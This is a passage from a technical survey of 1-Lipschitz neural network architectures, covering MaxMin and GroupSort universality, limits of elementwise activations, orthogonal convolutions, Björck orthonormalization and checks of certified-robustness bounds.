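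The proof of the lemma gives a bound without this gap. Dividing the cube of inputs into N = ⌈√d/ε⌉^d small cubes puts every input within ε/2 of the centre of one of them. For each pair of centres, some 1-Lipschitz linear function equals the target at both. Two 1-Lipschitz functions that agree at a centre differ by at most ε within a distance of ε/2, so the maximum of N minima, each taken over N of these linear functions, stays within ε of the target. The network has depth 2⌈log₂ N⌉ + 1 and size proportional to N², or (√d/ε)^(2d). When d is above 2, this size grows more slowly with 1/ε than the published bound.

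For two inputs and an error of 0.1, N² is 50,625. For ten inputs and the same error, it is about 10³⁰, so the theorem isn't useful for choosing the size of an image classifier.

### Three layers are enough with FullSort

MaxMin networks need more depth as the number of pieces grows. Cohen and colleagues proved that FullSort networks with three weight matrices and two sorts can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in maximum-coordinate distance. All three matrices have infinity-norm 1, but the width is unlimited.

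Any piecewise linear function can be written as a minimum of maxima, each taken over a set of linear pieces. The first layer computes all the pieces and adds a different offset to each set. As in the conversion from FullSort to MaxMin, the offsets keep the sets separate during sorting, so each maximum has a known position in the output. The second matrix selects the maxima, its biases remove the offsets, and the second sort finds the smallest maximum.

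The W-shaped function is the minimum of max(x + 1, −x − 1) and max(x − 1, 1 − x). For inputs between −3 and 3, adding 10 to the first pair and 20 to the second keeps the pairs from overlapping, so sorting all four numbers in ascending order always puts the two maxima in second and fourth place. At x = −3, the pairs are (−2, 2) and (−4, 4), which become (8, 12) and (16, 24). Subtracting the offsets from 12 and 24 leaves 2 and 4, and the smaller, 2, is the correct output.

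One step of the published proof needs to be corrected. To separate two points, Cohen and colleagues use linear functions whose coefficients are proportional to the difference between the points. For example, if the points differ by 1 in both of two coordinates, the coefficients are (1, 1), and the function has Lipschitz constant 2 in maximum-coordinate distance. A function that uses only the coordinate in which the points differ most has Lipschitz constant 1, and the rest of the proof still holds.

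It is unclear whether two weight matrices would suffice. Cohen and colleagues trained FullSort networks to fit a surface made of three planes. Networks with three matrices fitted it, but those with two did not. A network with two matrices sorts only once, so its output gives the same fixed weights to the largest value, the second largest and so on for every input. A second sort allows the network to discard values between the two sorts. This explains the failure but does not prove that every network with two matrices must fail.

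The theoretical advantage of three weight matrices did not appear in their MNIST classifiers. A network with two weight matrices and groups of ten gave the best certificates in maximum-coordinate distance. They saw no sign of overfitting and concluded that the main difficulty was training.

### Boolean functions and the limits of elementwise activations

The absolute value is as expressive as MaxMin under a spectral norm bound, but not under an infinity-norm bound. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) proves a limit on the expressiveness of every network that combines infinity-norm-bounded layers with 1-Lipschitz activations acting on each unit separately.

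Zhang and colleagues consider Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The function OR, for example, is 1 if at least one input is 1. Any two different Boolean inputs are exactly 1 apart in maximum-coordinate distance, so some 1-Lipschitz classifier certifies all of them at a radius of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues show that for OR and every other nonconstant Boolean function whose output doesn't depend on the order of its d inputs, there is a dataset on which these networks cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d). With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, this limit is about 0.0006.

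The maximum of d numbers extends OR to continuous inputs and shows where the limit comes from. We compare the zero vector with the d vectors that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For each unit in the network, we add up the absolute changes in its value between the zero vector and each of these d vectors.

1. For an input coordinate the sum is 1, because only one of the d vectors changes it.
2. A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 cannot have a larger sum than the largest among its inputs.
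3. A 1-Lipschitz activation on a single unit cannot increase any of the changes.

The output's changes therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/d. The true maximum changes by 1 every time, so the network is wrong by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at one of the points. Zhang and colleagues prove the same bound for the minimum, the median and every other value in sorted order. A network that always outputs 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2 on inputs between 0 and 1, so when d is large, a trained network can hardly improve on a constant.

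With two inputs, the error is at least 1/4, even if the activation is the absolute value. To compute max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2, the first layer can produce (x + y)/2 and (x − y)/2 within the weight bound, but adding (x + y)/2 and |x − y|/2 requires the weight row (1, 1), whose absolute sum is 2. Neumayer and colleagues showed in 2022 that a suitable activation on single units is enough for functions of one input, and asked whether this holds in higher dimensions. The minimum error of 1/4 shows that it does not for maximum-coordinate distance.

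MaxMin avoids this limit because it compares two units directly. The larger of two values can change whenever either of them does, so each MaxMin layer can double the sum of changes. With M weight matrices, the sum can reach 2^(M−1), and the lower bound on the error becomes 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a MaxMin network with 11 weight matrices approximates the maximum with an error of at least 1/3, while one with 13 can compute it exactly. Sorting in groups of k can multiply the sum by k, so sorting all d values as a single group computes the maximum in one step.

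Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network able to represent any Boolean function of d inputs needs a depth proportional to d. They first show that any Boolean function a MaxMin network can represent can also be represented by a network of the same shape with at most one nonzero weight per row, equal to 1 or −1. Such a network is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, and a circuit with M layers has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates. Claude Shannon showed that most Boolean functions need on the order of 2^d/d gates. Shallow MaxMin networks are therefore not universal at any width. This is consistent with Theorem 3, which puts no limit on depth.

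### Monotone functions

Some applications need a function that never decreases when certain inputs grow. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, obtain one by adding a linear term to a GroupSort network g:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotone inputs).

If every partial derivative of g lies between −λ and λ, the derivatives of f with respect to the monotone inputs lie between 0 and 2λ, so f never decreases as these inputs increase, even far from the training data.

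Where f is flat, g must use its full slope. For one input and λ = 1, g(x) = |x| gives f(x) = x + |x|, which is zero for negative x and rises with slope 2 for positive x. A ReLU network with the same weight bounds can reach only |x|/2, so f would have a slope of 0.5 for negative x instead of being flat.

The bound on g has to use the 1-norm as the distance between inputs, because this limits each partial derivative separately, whereas a Euclidean bound limits them jointly. With two monotone inputs, g would need the gradient (−λ, −λ) to make f flat in both. That gradient has length λ√2, which exceeds a Euclidean bound of λ. Under that bound, if the two derivatives of f are equal, neither can fall below 0.29λ.

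Theorem 3 with p = 1 provides the required networks, with all outputs multiplied by λ. If a function's derivatives lie in the permitted ranges, subtracting the linear term leaves a function that is λ-Lipschitz in the 1-norm, which g can approximate. Nolte and colleagues add that Householder networks inherit the universal approximation property, which they do because they include MaxMin. However, the bound on g fails at angles where the activation is not 1-Lipschitz in maximum-coordinate distance.

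Nolte and colleagues developed the method for LHCb, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN that must select which proton collisions to record in real time. Particles containing a heavy quark typically travel a measurable distance before they decay, and their decay products have large momentum perpendicular to the beam. Detector faults can also produce extreme values, and many of these are labeled as background in the training data, so an unconstrained classifier could learn to reject the unusual events that physicists most want to keep. The monotone network's score for an event cannot fall as the distance or momentum increases. LHCb was using the network to select data in 2022.

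## What is known when weights are bounded in the Euclidean norm

Certificates in Euclidean distance usually rely on weight matrices with spectral norm at most one. The 2019 universality theorem for MaxMin networks does not cover this case. Anil and colleagues left it open, but they state in their conclusion that GroupSort with orthonormal matrices can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. In 2026, Rosseau and colleagues repeated this claim and wrongly credited Anil and colleagues with proving a density theorem for orthogonal weights.

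In October 2026 Brau and colleagues still described the step from maximum-coordinate to Euclidean distance as "not immediate", and they cited no proof. The question appears to be open for functions of several inputs, but a folding argument below settles it in favour of MaxMin for functions of one input on a bounded interval.

The difficulty comes from bounding each layer separately. Neumayer and colleagues point out that ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, in any p-norm, when the 1-Lipschitz constraint applies only to the network as a whole.

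### A zigzag that MaxMin networks cannot represent

Prach and Lampert found a simple function of one input that separates the activations:

N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −1/2, −x for −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, and x − 1 for x ≥ 1/2.

The piecewise linear function N has slopes 1, −1 and 1. No network with absolute-value activations and weight matrices of spectral norm at most one computes N on the whole real line. The proof traces the input through the network to the first layer that acts on it nonlinearly.

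1. Take the first layer in which the absolute value has a kink. The values entering it are still linear in x, so they have the form θx + b, and ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 because the earlier layers are 1-Lipschitz. Choose a unit with a kink, let t ≠ 0 be its entry in θ, and let x₀ be the input at which the unit is zero.
2. Compare the inputs x₀ − r and x₀ + r. The squared distance between their vectors is at most 4r², and the chosen unit contributes 4t²r² of it.
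3. The absolute value gives this unit the same output at both inputs, so its contribution disappears. No other unit's contribution grows, which leaves a squared distance of at most 4r²(1 − t²).
4. Later layers cannot increase the distance, so the network's two outputs differ by at most 2r√(1 − t²).
5. For large r, N(x₀ + r) − N(x₀ − r) = 2r − 2. This exceeds the limit once r is large enough, so the network does not compute N.

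The argument rules out every nonlinear function whose slope is 1 for both large positive and large negative inputs, including soft thresholding. It also allows units that pass their input through unchanged, so it covers MaxMin, which can be built from such units, absolute values and orthogonal matrices. It also covers larger GroupSort groups and Householder activations, because they reduce to MaxMin.

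Prach and Lampert extend the result to every elementwise activation with two linear pieces. If the slopes are s₁ and s₂ and the kink is at zero, the activation equals

(s₁ + s₂)/2 · x + (s₂ − s₁)/2 · |x|.

The absolute values of the two coefficients add up to at most 1, so a norm-bounded absolute-value network with pass-through units can compute it.

Under the 2019 row-by-row bounds, a MaxMin network represents N exactly, because N(x) = max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1). The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1, 1). Each of its rows has norm 1, but the matrix's spectral norm is √3.

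### The same function on a bounded interval

The proof needs inputs that are far apart. If t = 0.1, the contradiction appears only when r exceeds about 200. In practice inputs are bounded, and for bounded inputs the answer depends on the interval they lie in.

On [−1.5, 1.5], two folds represent N exactly:

N(x) = 1/2 − ||x − 1/2| − 1|.

On [−3, 3], exact representation is impossible, but for a different reason. Let w be the output row of a MaxMin network that computes N, and let h(x) be the output of its last MaxMin layer. The product w·h(x) changes at a rate of 1 or −1, but w and the rate of change of h each have length at most 1. Hence h moves only along w, so h(x) = h₀ + N(x)w for a fixed vector h₀. The difference between the maximum and the minimum of a MaxMin pair is then a nonnegative linear function of N(x). Since N(x) ranges from −2 to 2, this difference can reach zero only at the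 two ends of the interval, unless it is zero throughout. The layer therefore never switches between keeping and swapping a pair, so it acts as a fixed permutation. Merging it with its neighbours and repeating the argument shows that the network computes a linear function, but N is not linear.

Neither proof excludes a close approximation. Prach and Lampert tested whether one is possible by training networks with three dense layers of width 40 on 1,000 random points from [−3, 3], using a rescaling method that keeps spectral norms at or below one. After 1,000 epochs, the networks with ReLU, MaxMin and the absolute value were still visibly wrong. Prach and Lampert write that approximating N well with MaxMin seems impossible even for bounded inputs, but three layers are too few to support that conclusion.

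A deeper network with only two units per layer does approximate N well. Its two hidden values are the coordinates of a point in the plane. The network first maps x to (−0.966x, 0.259x), which lies on a straight line through the origin. It then folds the plane four times, each time along a line through a = (0.483, −0.129) or b = (−0.483, 0.129), the positions of x = −1/2 and x = 1/2. Each fold keeps the side containing the origin in place and reflects the other side onto it. A MaxMin layer can do this with a rotation and a bias before and after it. The table lists each line's angle to the first axis and the positions of the two ends of the interval as the plane is folded.

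| Step | x = −3 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2.90, −0.78) | (−2.90, 0.78) |
| Fold through b at 147.6° | (2.90, −0.78) | (−2.09, 2.04) |
| Fold through a at 107.0° | (−1.16, −2.02) | (−2.09, 2.04) |
| Fold through b at 72.6° | (−1.16, −2.02) | (1.93, 0.78) |
| Fold through a at 32.0° | (−1.93, −0.78) | (1.93, 0.78) |

The points a and b do not move, and the pieces between these four points remain straight. The network outputs the first coordinate, which is therefore 0.966·N(x) on all of [−3, 3], up to the rounding of the angles. The largest error is 0.068. Five folds with other angles give 0.996·N(x) and an error below 0.008.

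### Every function of one input

The angles come from working backwards from the curve (0.966·N(x), 0.259x), a slightly opened zigzag as long as the interval. Each step uses a line that touches the curve at a corner and has the whole curve on one side. Reflecting the part of the curve before or after that corner across the line opens the corner and brings no two points closer together. Repeating this straightens the curve, and the network's folds are the same reflections in reverse order.

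The method works for any function on an interval whose slopes are all 1 or −1:

1. Extend the two end pieces until each is longer than all the others together, and open the zigzag slightly, as above.
2. At each step, choose the reflection that increases the distances between corners and ends the most. The length of the curve limits these distances, so the curve approaches a final shape.
3. In that shape no corner can be an extreme point of the curve, since another reflection would still open it. The curve therefore lies on the segment between its two ends.
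4. A corner that starts partly open never closes again, so the curve runs along this segment without turning back. The final shape is a straight line.
5. After enough steps the curve is nearly straight. A network that starts from an exactly straight line and applies the folds makes only a small error, because folds never increase distances.

Zigzag functions with slopes 1 and −1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded interval arbitrarily well. MaxMin networks with bounded spectral norms can therefore also approximate any such function of one input arbitrarily well, even with two units per layer. Neither Prach and Lampert nor Neumayer and colleagues give this argument. The argument does not limit the depth needed, so it does not guarantee that a network of practical size can fit a given function.

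### The N-activation

Prach and Lampert turn their zigzag into an activation with two learnable thresholds for each unit. If a is the smaller threshold and b the larger, then

N(x; a, b) = x − 2a for x ≤ a, −x for a ≤ x ≤ b, and x − 2b for x ≥ b.

The function N(x) above has thresholds a = −1/2 and b = 1/2. The slope is always 1 or −1, so the activation preserves the gradient norm while acting on each unit separately. When both thresholds are zero, the activation is the identity. When b = 0 and a is very low, it equals the absolute value for all inputs above a.

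Their Theorem 2 shows that an N-activation network of width 2 can exactly represent any 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one input on the whole line. For a function with k kinks, the network needs k + 5 linear layers, all 1-Lipschitz, and 3k/2 + 5 activations. Three of the activations are absolute values, which the theorem includes by letting a be minus infinity.

The proof first builds functions that never decrease. To give one stretch of the line a slope s between 0 and 1, split the signal with the column (α, β), apply the N-activation to the second unit only, and recombine with the row (α, β), where α² + β² = 1. Outside the thresholds the slope is α² + β² = 1, and between them it is α² − β², which the weights can set to s. Soft thresholding at level λ, for example, needs a slope of 0 in the middle, so α² = β² = 1/2 and the result is

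(x + N(x; −λ, λ))/2.

This is zero between −λ and λ, and equals x − λ above λ and x + λ below −λ.

Functions that also decrease need more N-activations. Each one reverses the part of the function between the highest local maximum and the lowest local minimum to its right, so the earlier layers have to produce a function with two fewer turning points. The absolute values then correct the slopes at both ends.

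Theorem 2 is limited to one input. For several inputs, Prach and Lampert do not prove that N-activation networks are universal.

### Learnable linear splines

A linear spline is a continuous function made of straight pieces. In a deep spline network, every unit has its own spline, and training adjusts the spline's shape along with the weights. Implementations usually fix a set of evenly spaced breakpoints and learn the spline's values there, which takes K + 2 parameters per unit for K breakpoints. The amount of computation needed to evaluate the spline does not depend on the number of breakpoints.

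Without weight bounds, linear-spline activations are no more expressive than ReLU, because a hidden layer of ReLU units can produce any linear spline. Under norm bounds, ReLU units cannot always replace a spline, because the sizes of the slope changes in a network with one hidden layer cannot add up to more than those in its activation. The total is 1 for ReLU, 2 for the absolute value and 4 for N, so a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent neither of the other two.

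Neumayer and colleagues prove that splines with three linear pieces are enough, because any 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable is a composition of 1-Lipschitz splines with at most three pieces each. For example, the triangular bump ReLU(1 − |x|) has four pieces, with slopes 0, 1, −1 and 0, but it is a composition of 1 − |x| and ReLU, which have two pieces each.

Their Theorem 4.3 extends this to whole networks. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, networks with p-norm-bounded weights and three-piece spline activations can approximate, as closely as desired, any network with the same kind of weight bounds and arbitrary 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each unit separately. The proof replaces each activation with a chain of three-piece splines with identity matrices between them, so the new network may be much deeper. The theorem holds for every p from 1 to infinity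 and for any number of outputs.

The result shows that three-piece splines are the most expressive elementwise activations. They are not universal in maximum-coordinate distance, because the limit that Zhang and colleagues proved applies to every elementwise activation. Neumayer and colleagues leave open whether the splines are universal in Euclidean distance.

Under spectral norm bounds, spline networks can represent every function that GroupSort networks can, since the identity and the absolute value are both splines. Neumayer and colleagues knew of no way to rewrite a spline network with GroupSort. N-activation networks can represent exactly the same functions as spline networks because, by Theorem 2, a small N-activation network can replace each spline.

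On a bounded set of inputs, the folding construction can approximate each spline in a network with a two-unit MaxMin network. Placing these small networks side by side gives block-diagonal matrices whose spectral norm is still at most one, and the later layers do not magnify the approximation errors. MaxMin, Householder, N-activation and spline networks can therefore approximate the same functions on bounded sets, so the open Euclidean question has the same answer for all four. They still differ in how many layers they need and how easily they train.

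### Residual networks with ReLU

Murari and colleagues prove two universality theorems for networks that contain residual layers of the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b). Both concern functions with one output on a closed and bounded set, with distances between inputs measured in the Euclidean norm.

The networks in Theorem 3.1 can have any width and consist of a linear layer Q, any number of residual layers and an output row of length 1. In each residual layer, W has spectral norm at most 1 and τ lies between 0 and 2. The theorem states that the 1-Lipschitz networks of this form can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. By Theorem 3.2, they also represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function exactly on the whole input space.

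Neither theorem limits the norm of Q. To represent N, the network computes the lines x + 1, −x and x − 1 in its first layer, then takes a minimum and a maximum with residual layers. The matrix Q is again the column (1, −1, 1), with spectral norm √3. The network is 1-Lipschitz, but multiplying the layer bounds gives a Lipschitz bound of only √3. For a function with m linear pieces, the same construction can give a bound of √m or more.

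Murari and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover existing residual architectures, which do bound Q. They suggest leaving Q unconstrained and penalising gradients with norm above 1 at sampled inputs. This penalty does not guarantee a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so it cannot replace the layer bounds in a certificate.

If Q has norm at most 1, residual networks cannot represent N on the whole line either. Let θ be the line's direction before the first residual layer that bends it. For large r, this layer maps two points 2r apart in x to points that differ by about 2r(I − (τ/2)WᵀW)θ. This vector is shorter than 2r‖θ‖ unless τ = 0 or Wθ = 0, and in either case the layer would not bend the line. The rest of the first-kink proof applies unchanged.

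On bounded sets, residual ReLU networks with a bounded Q are at least as expressive as MaxMin networks. A residual layer with a single row in W is a fold, and a large bias turns it into a reflection of the whole set. Sequences of reflections produce every orthogonal matrix and every shift. Murari and colleagues show that residual layers also include all symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Every square matrix of spectral norm at most 1 is the product of an orthogonal matrix and one of these symmetric matrices, so residual layers can reproduce the linear layers and activations of a MaxMin network.

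The case against ReLU therefore does not extend to residual layers. Brau and colleagues cite Theorem 3.1 as evidence that the residual term is enough for expressivity in layers now in use, but the theorem supports this only when Q is free.

### A narrow network with MaxMin

Theorem 4.1 of Murari and colleagues concerns their networks with d inputs and d + 3 units per layer, in which every layer, including Q, is bounded. The hidden vector consists of three single numbers followed by a block of d numbers. Each nonlinear layer applies MaxMin to the first two numbers, leaves the third unchanged and applies a ReLU residual layer to the block. Linear maps between these layers carry information between the parts of the vector.

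The weight bounds work block by block:

- In Q, the part that feeds each block has spectral norm at most 1.
- In each later matrix, the spectral norms of the parts that feed a given block add up to at most 1.
- In the output row, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

These rules keep each block, and therefore the output, a 1-Lipschitz function of the network's input. The networks can represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function, so they can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if their depth is unlimited.

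The theorem still does not settle the spectral question, because the individual matrices can have spectral norms above one. One matrix in the proof copies the input x and also computes a linear piece c·x. If c has length 1, the matrix sends x = c to a vector that contains both c and the number 1, and this vector has length √2. The theorem also gives little support to ReLU, since the proof sets the ReLU part to the identity and MaxMin provides all the nonlinearity. The paper reports no experiments with the architecture.

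### More than one output

The 2019 result for several outputs applies only when the distance between outputs is measured by the largest coordinate difference. Brau and colleagues remark that universality is known only for one output, and none of these papers contradicts this for Euclidean distance between outputs.

The closest result is Lemma 5.1 of Murari and colleagues, which shows that residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with c outputs. The approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. In the proof, each output is 1-Lipschitz separately, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network can be as large as √c, or about 3.16 for ten outputs.

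Bounding the Lipschitz constant of each score separately still allows certificates, but with the smaller radius margin/2. With two classes, a single 1-Lipschitz function is enough, so the results for one output apply directly.

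## Pairing the activation with linear layers and checking the network

A sorting or reflecting activation preserves the gradient's norm, but the linear layers around it can still shrink the gradient. Spectral normalization fixes only the largest singular value of each weight matrix at one. A matrix with singular values 2, 1 and 0.2 ends up with 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and a gradient along the direction with the smallest singular value loses 90% of its length. Anil and colleagues found that training rarely raises all the singular values to one.

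### Setting every singular value to one

Suppose a network has a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most one, and a gradient of norm one at almost every input. By Theorem 2 of Anil and colleagues, one can replace each weight matrix with an orthonormal one, whose singular values all equal one, without changing the function the network computes. A square orthonormal matrix is orthogonal, a wide one has orthonormal rows, and a tall one has orthonormal columns.

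The proof looks at one weight matrix W at a time.

1. Let g be the gradient at the layer's output. Every layer of such a network must preserve the gradient norm, so ‖Wᵀg‖ = ‖g‖.
2. Write W = UΣVᵀ, with singular values σᵢ on the diagonal of Σ and output directions uᵢ as the columns of U. Then ‖Wᵀg‖² = Σσᵢ²(uᵢ·g)². This equals ‖g‖² only if g has no component along any uᵢ whose singular value is below one.
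3. Raise all the singular values to one. The layer's output moves only along those directions uᵢ, and the gradient of the network's output along them is zero. The network's output therefore stays the same.

The third step has a gap. The gradient is zero along those directions at the values the old matrix produces, but the new matrix produces other values, where the later layers may behave differently. For example, a network can compute |x₁| from two inputs using a first matrix with two identical rows, (1, 0)/√2, the absolute value as its activation, and the output row (1, 1)/√2. The first matrix has singular values 1 and 0. If an orthogonal matrix with rows q₁ and q₂ replaces it, the network computes (|q₁·x| + |q₂·x|)/√2. This is a different function, because it is zero only at the origin, while |x₁| is zero along a line.

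In this example, changing the output row as well solves the problem, because the identity matrix followed by the row (1, 0) also gives |x₁|. The published proof changes one matrix at a time, so it does not show that such a joint change always exists. Stronger support for orthonormal weights comes from experiments and from backpropagation, where a square or wide orthonormal matrix cannot shrink any gradient.

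### Björck orthonormalization

To obtain orthonormal weights, Anil and colleagues use an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. Its simplest version repeats the step

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)).

The step keeps the singular vectors of A unchanged and maps each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Once a singular value is close to one, each step roughly squares its error. Small singular values take longer because a step multiplies them by at most 1.5. A singular value of 0.01 takes 15 steps to come within a millionth of one, and a singular value of zero stays at zero.

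The algorithm converges if all the singular values are initially greater than zero and at most one. To keep them at or below one, a program can first divide the matrix by any upper bound on its spectral norm, such as its infinity-norm times the square root of its number of rows. This bound is quick to compute but often far too large, so dividing by it makes the singular values small and slows convergence. Dividing by the spectral norm itself is faster overall.

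Anil and colleagues found about 15 steps sufficient, but used only two or three in each forward pass during training and 15 or more at the end. Each step changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, which never exceeds 1 when σ is between 0 and 1. Stopping early therefore keeps the matrix 1-Lipschitz, although it doesn't fully preserve gradient norm. Ten steps on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix took 0.21 seconds. After training, a program can store the final matrix instead of running the algorithm again.

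Parseval networks, an older method, take a similar step after each training update, but with a factor β instead of ½. At a typical β of 0.0003, fifty steps raise a singular value by at most 1.5%, so the weights can stay far from orthonormal.

Anil and colleagues compared Björck orthonormalization with spectral normalization on the single-cone test, using three hidden layers of 512 units and tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The orthonormal networks came closer to the true distance in fewer training steps, and their advantage grew with the input dimension. MaxMin also produced higher estimates with orthonormal weights in the earlier comparison of real and generated images, but its clean MNIST error was almost the same under either constraint.

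### Orthogonal convolutions

A convolution acts on the whole image as one large matrix, and that matrix must be orthogonal. Normalizing the kernel is not enough. For example, the one-channel kernel (0.707, 0.707) has length one, but it multiplies a constant signal by 1.41 and turns an alternating signal of 1 and −1 into zero.

The table lists the main constructions that Brau and colleagues review. In the formulas, A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.

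| Layer | Construction | Effect on the gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Block convolution (BCOP) | Composes small orthogonal kernels | Preserves it |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ at each frequency | Preserves it |
| Skew orthogonal | exp(A), as a truncated series | Preserves it up to the truncation error |
| Almost-orthogonal | Rescales the columns of the weight matrix | Only bounds it |
| Convex potential, SDP-based | Residual layer with a ReLU inside | Only bounds it |
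| Sandwich | An activation between two matched matrices | Only bounds it |

Li and colleagues introduced the block convolution in 2019. It builds a large kernel from pieces that cover 1 × 1, 1 × 2 or 2 × 1 pixels. For example, a 1 × 2 piece can shift half of the channels by one pixel and leave the rest in place. This moves values without changing the norm of the whole vector.

The Cayley layer uses the Fourier transform to split a convolution on a wrapped-around image into a separate small matrix for each frequency, then makes each matrix orthogonal. It needs a Fourier transform and its inverse in every forward pass, even after training.

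The skew orthogonal layer uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, which is orthogonal. The original code evaluates the series I + A + A²/2 + … for every input. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the kernel of the exponential once per training update, which saves memory.

Existing proofs for this layer assume that images wrap around at the edges, but the code pads them with zeros, and Boissin and colleagues say the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine. In the original code, the padding is harmless at stride 1 because it amounts to deleting the rows and columns of an infinite convolution matrix that lie outside the image. The remaining matrix is still skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal. If the code instead computes the exponential's kernel first and pads afterwards, the layer remains 1-Lipschitz but loses some gradient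 norm at the edges.

Almost-orthogonal layers divide each column of the weight matrix θ by the square root of the sum of absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. If the columns of θ are perpendicular, the rescaled columns are orthonormal. Otherwise, some singular values are below 1. For instance, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has singular values 1.62 and 0.62, and rescaling changes them to 1 and 0.41.

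The last two rows of the table already contain a nonlinearity, so they need no separate activation. Replacing the ReLU inside a convex potential layer with MaxMin breaks the 1-Lipschitz bound. If the weight matrix is the identity, the layer becomes x − 2·MaxMin(x). Where MaxMin swaps the pair, an input change of (1, −1) produces an output change of (3, −3), so the Lipschitz constant is 3.

The Orthogonium library offers most of these layers for PyTorch, along with MaxMin, the absolute value and Householder activations of orders 1 and 2. Its default is a version of the block convolution that also handles strides, dilation and channel groups. On ImageNet with batches of 256, Boissin and colleagues found that this version took at most 1.13 times as long to run as an ordinary convolution.

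### Other operations that change the gradient norm

A layer with more outputs than inputs loses the part of the gradient outside its column space. If its weight matrix is the single column (1, −1)/√2, the gradient (0.707, −0.707) passes through at full length, but (0.707, 0.707) becomes zero. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs preserves the gradient's norm if its rows are orthonormal, although it discards information in the forward pass.

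**Pooling.** Max pooling can preserve the gradient norm, although Anil and colleagues write that it prevents this. If the windows don't overlap, the backward pass places each gradient entry at the position of its window's maximum, which leaves the norm unchanged. The gradient norm can still shrink if a later layer widens the network again. This may be why maxout, which keeps one value per group, did worse than MaxMin in the distance tests. With overlapping 3 × 3 windows at stride 2, a single pixel can be the maximum of four windows, so the pooling layer has Lipschitz constant 2 and invalidates the certificate. Averaging over separate 2 × 2 windows halves the gradient norm, and multiplying the output by 2 restores it.

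Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation. Unless the learned scale compensates, a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 has its gradient multiplied by 10, and one with a standard deviation of 5 has its gradient divided by 5. Orthogonium replaces batch normalization with a layer that only subtracts the mean. After training, the mean is a constant, so the layer's Jacobian is the identity.

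A skip connection outputs x + f(x), which can have Lipschitz constant 2 when f has constant 1. Averaging x and f(x) restores the bound of 1, but the two terms can cancel, and they cancel completely when f(x) = −x. Orthogonium also has a block that applies f to half of the channels and leaves the other half unchanged, which preserves the gradient norm whenever f does.

### Testing the layers and the network

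A check can proceed from the smallest component to the whole network:

1. Compute the activation's full Jacobian at random inputs by automatic differentiation and find its singular values. Boissin and colleagues use 8 × 8 images or vectors of 64 values, and require a gradient-preserving activation to have all its singular values within 10⁻⁴ of one. Compare the Jacobian with finite differences too, to catch a backward pass that applies the wrong permutation.
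2. Build the matrix of each linear layer for a small image, using the real padding and stride, and compute its singular values. Repeat this after training, since the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of orthonormalization steps all affect the result.
3. Compute the singular values of the whole network's Jacobian on data and plot them against the permitted constant. Values well below it, like those of the MNIST network with ReLU described earlier, reveal unused slope. A value clearly above it proves that some layer breaks its bound.
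4. Compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and use that bound in the certificate. Jacobians at sampled inputs cannot replace it, because the steepest point may lie between the samples.

The smallest singular value matters as much as the largest. As described earlier, Orthogonium divides the Householder output by √2. Boissin and colleagues added this division after finding in tests that the original activation was √2-Lipschitz, but the published formula does not need it, so the code they tested must have differed from the formula. With this division, the published activation would pass a test of the upper limit alone but fail a test of both limits.

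The layers' Lipschitz constants multiply, so small errors compound. If each of 40 layers has a constant of 1 + 10⁻⁴, the product is 1.004. Boissin and colleagues allow an error of 0.005 for some methods, which over 40 layers could give a product of 1.22. A certificate computed with a constant of exactly one would then overstate the radius by up to 22%.

The same calculation applies to the truncated series in skew orthogonal convolutions. Keeping the first k terms of exp(A) leaves an error of at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!, where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm. For ‖A‖ = 1.8 and 12 terms, this is 2.42 × 10⁻⁶. Over 40 layers the constant is then at most about 1.0001, so dividing the certified radius by it barely reduces the radius. With ‖A‖ = 1 and six terms, the error can reach 1/720 per layer, and the bound for 40 layers rises to 1.057.

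### Why power iteration can give invalid certificates

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a matrix M as the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ for some vector v. No vector gives a ratio above the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. If the iteration stops too soon, it underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the certified radius.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values, and repeats this n times. The Frobenius norm of the result, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at least as large as its spectral norm. Taking the square root of this Frobenius norm n times therefore gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix. The bound tightens with each iteration because the largest singular value accounts for more of the Frobenius norm.

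The table shows both methods applied to the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, whose spectral norm is 1. Power iteration starts from the vector (0.1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.902 | 1.134 |
| 3 | 0.904 | 1.011 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 1.00002 |

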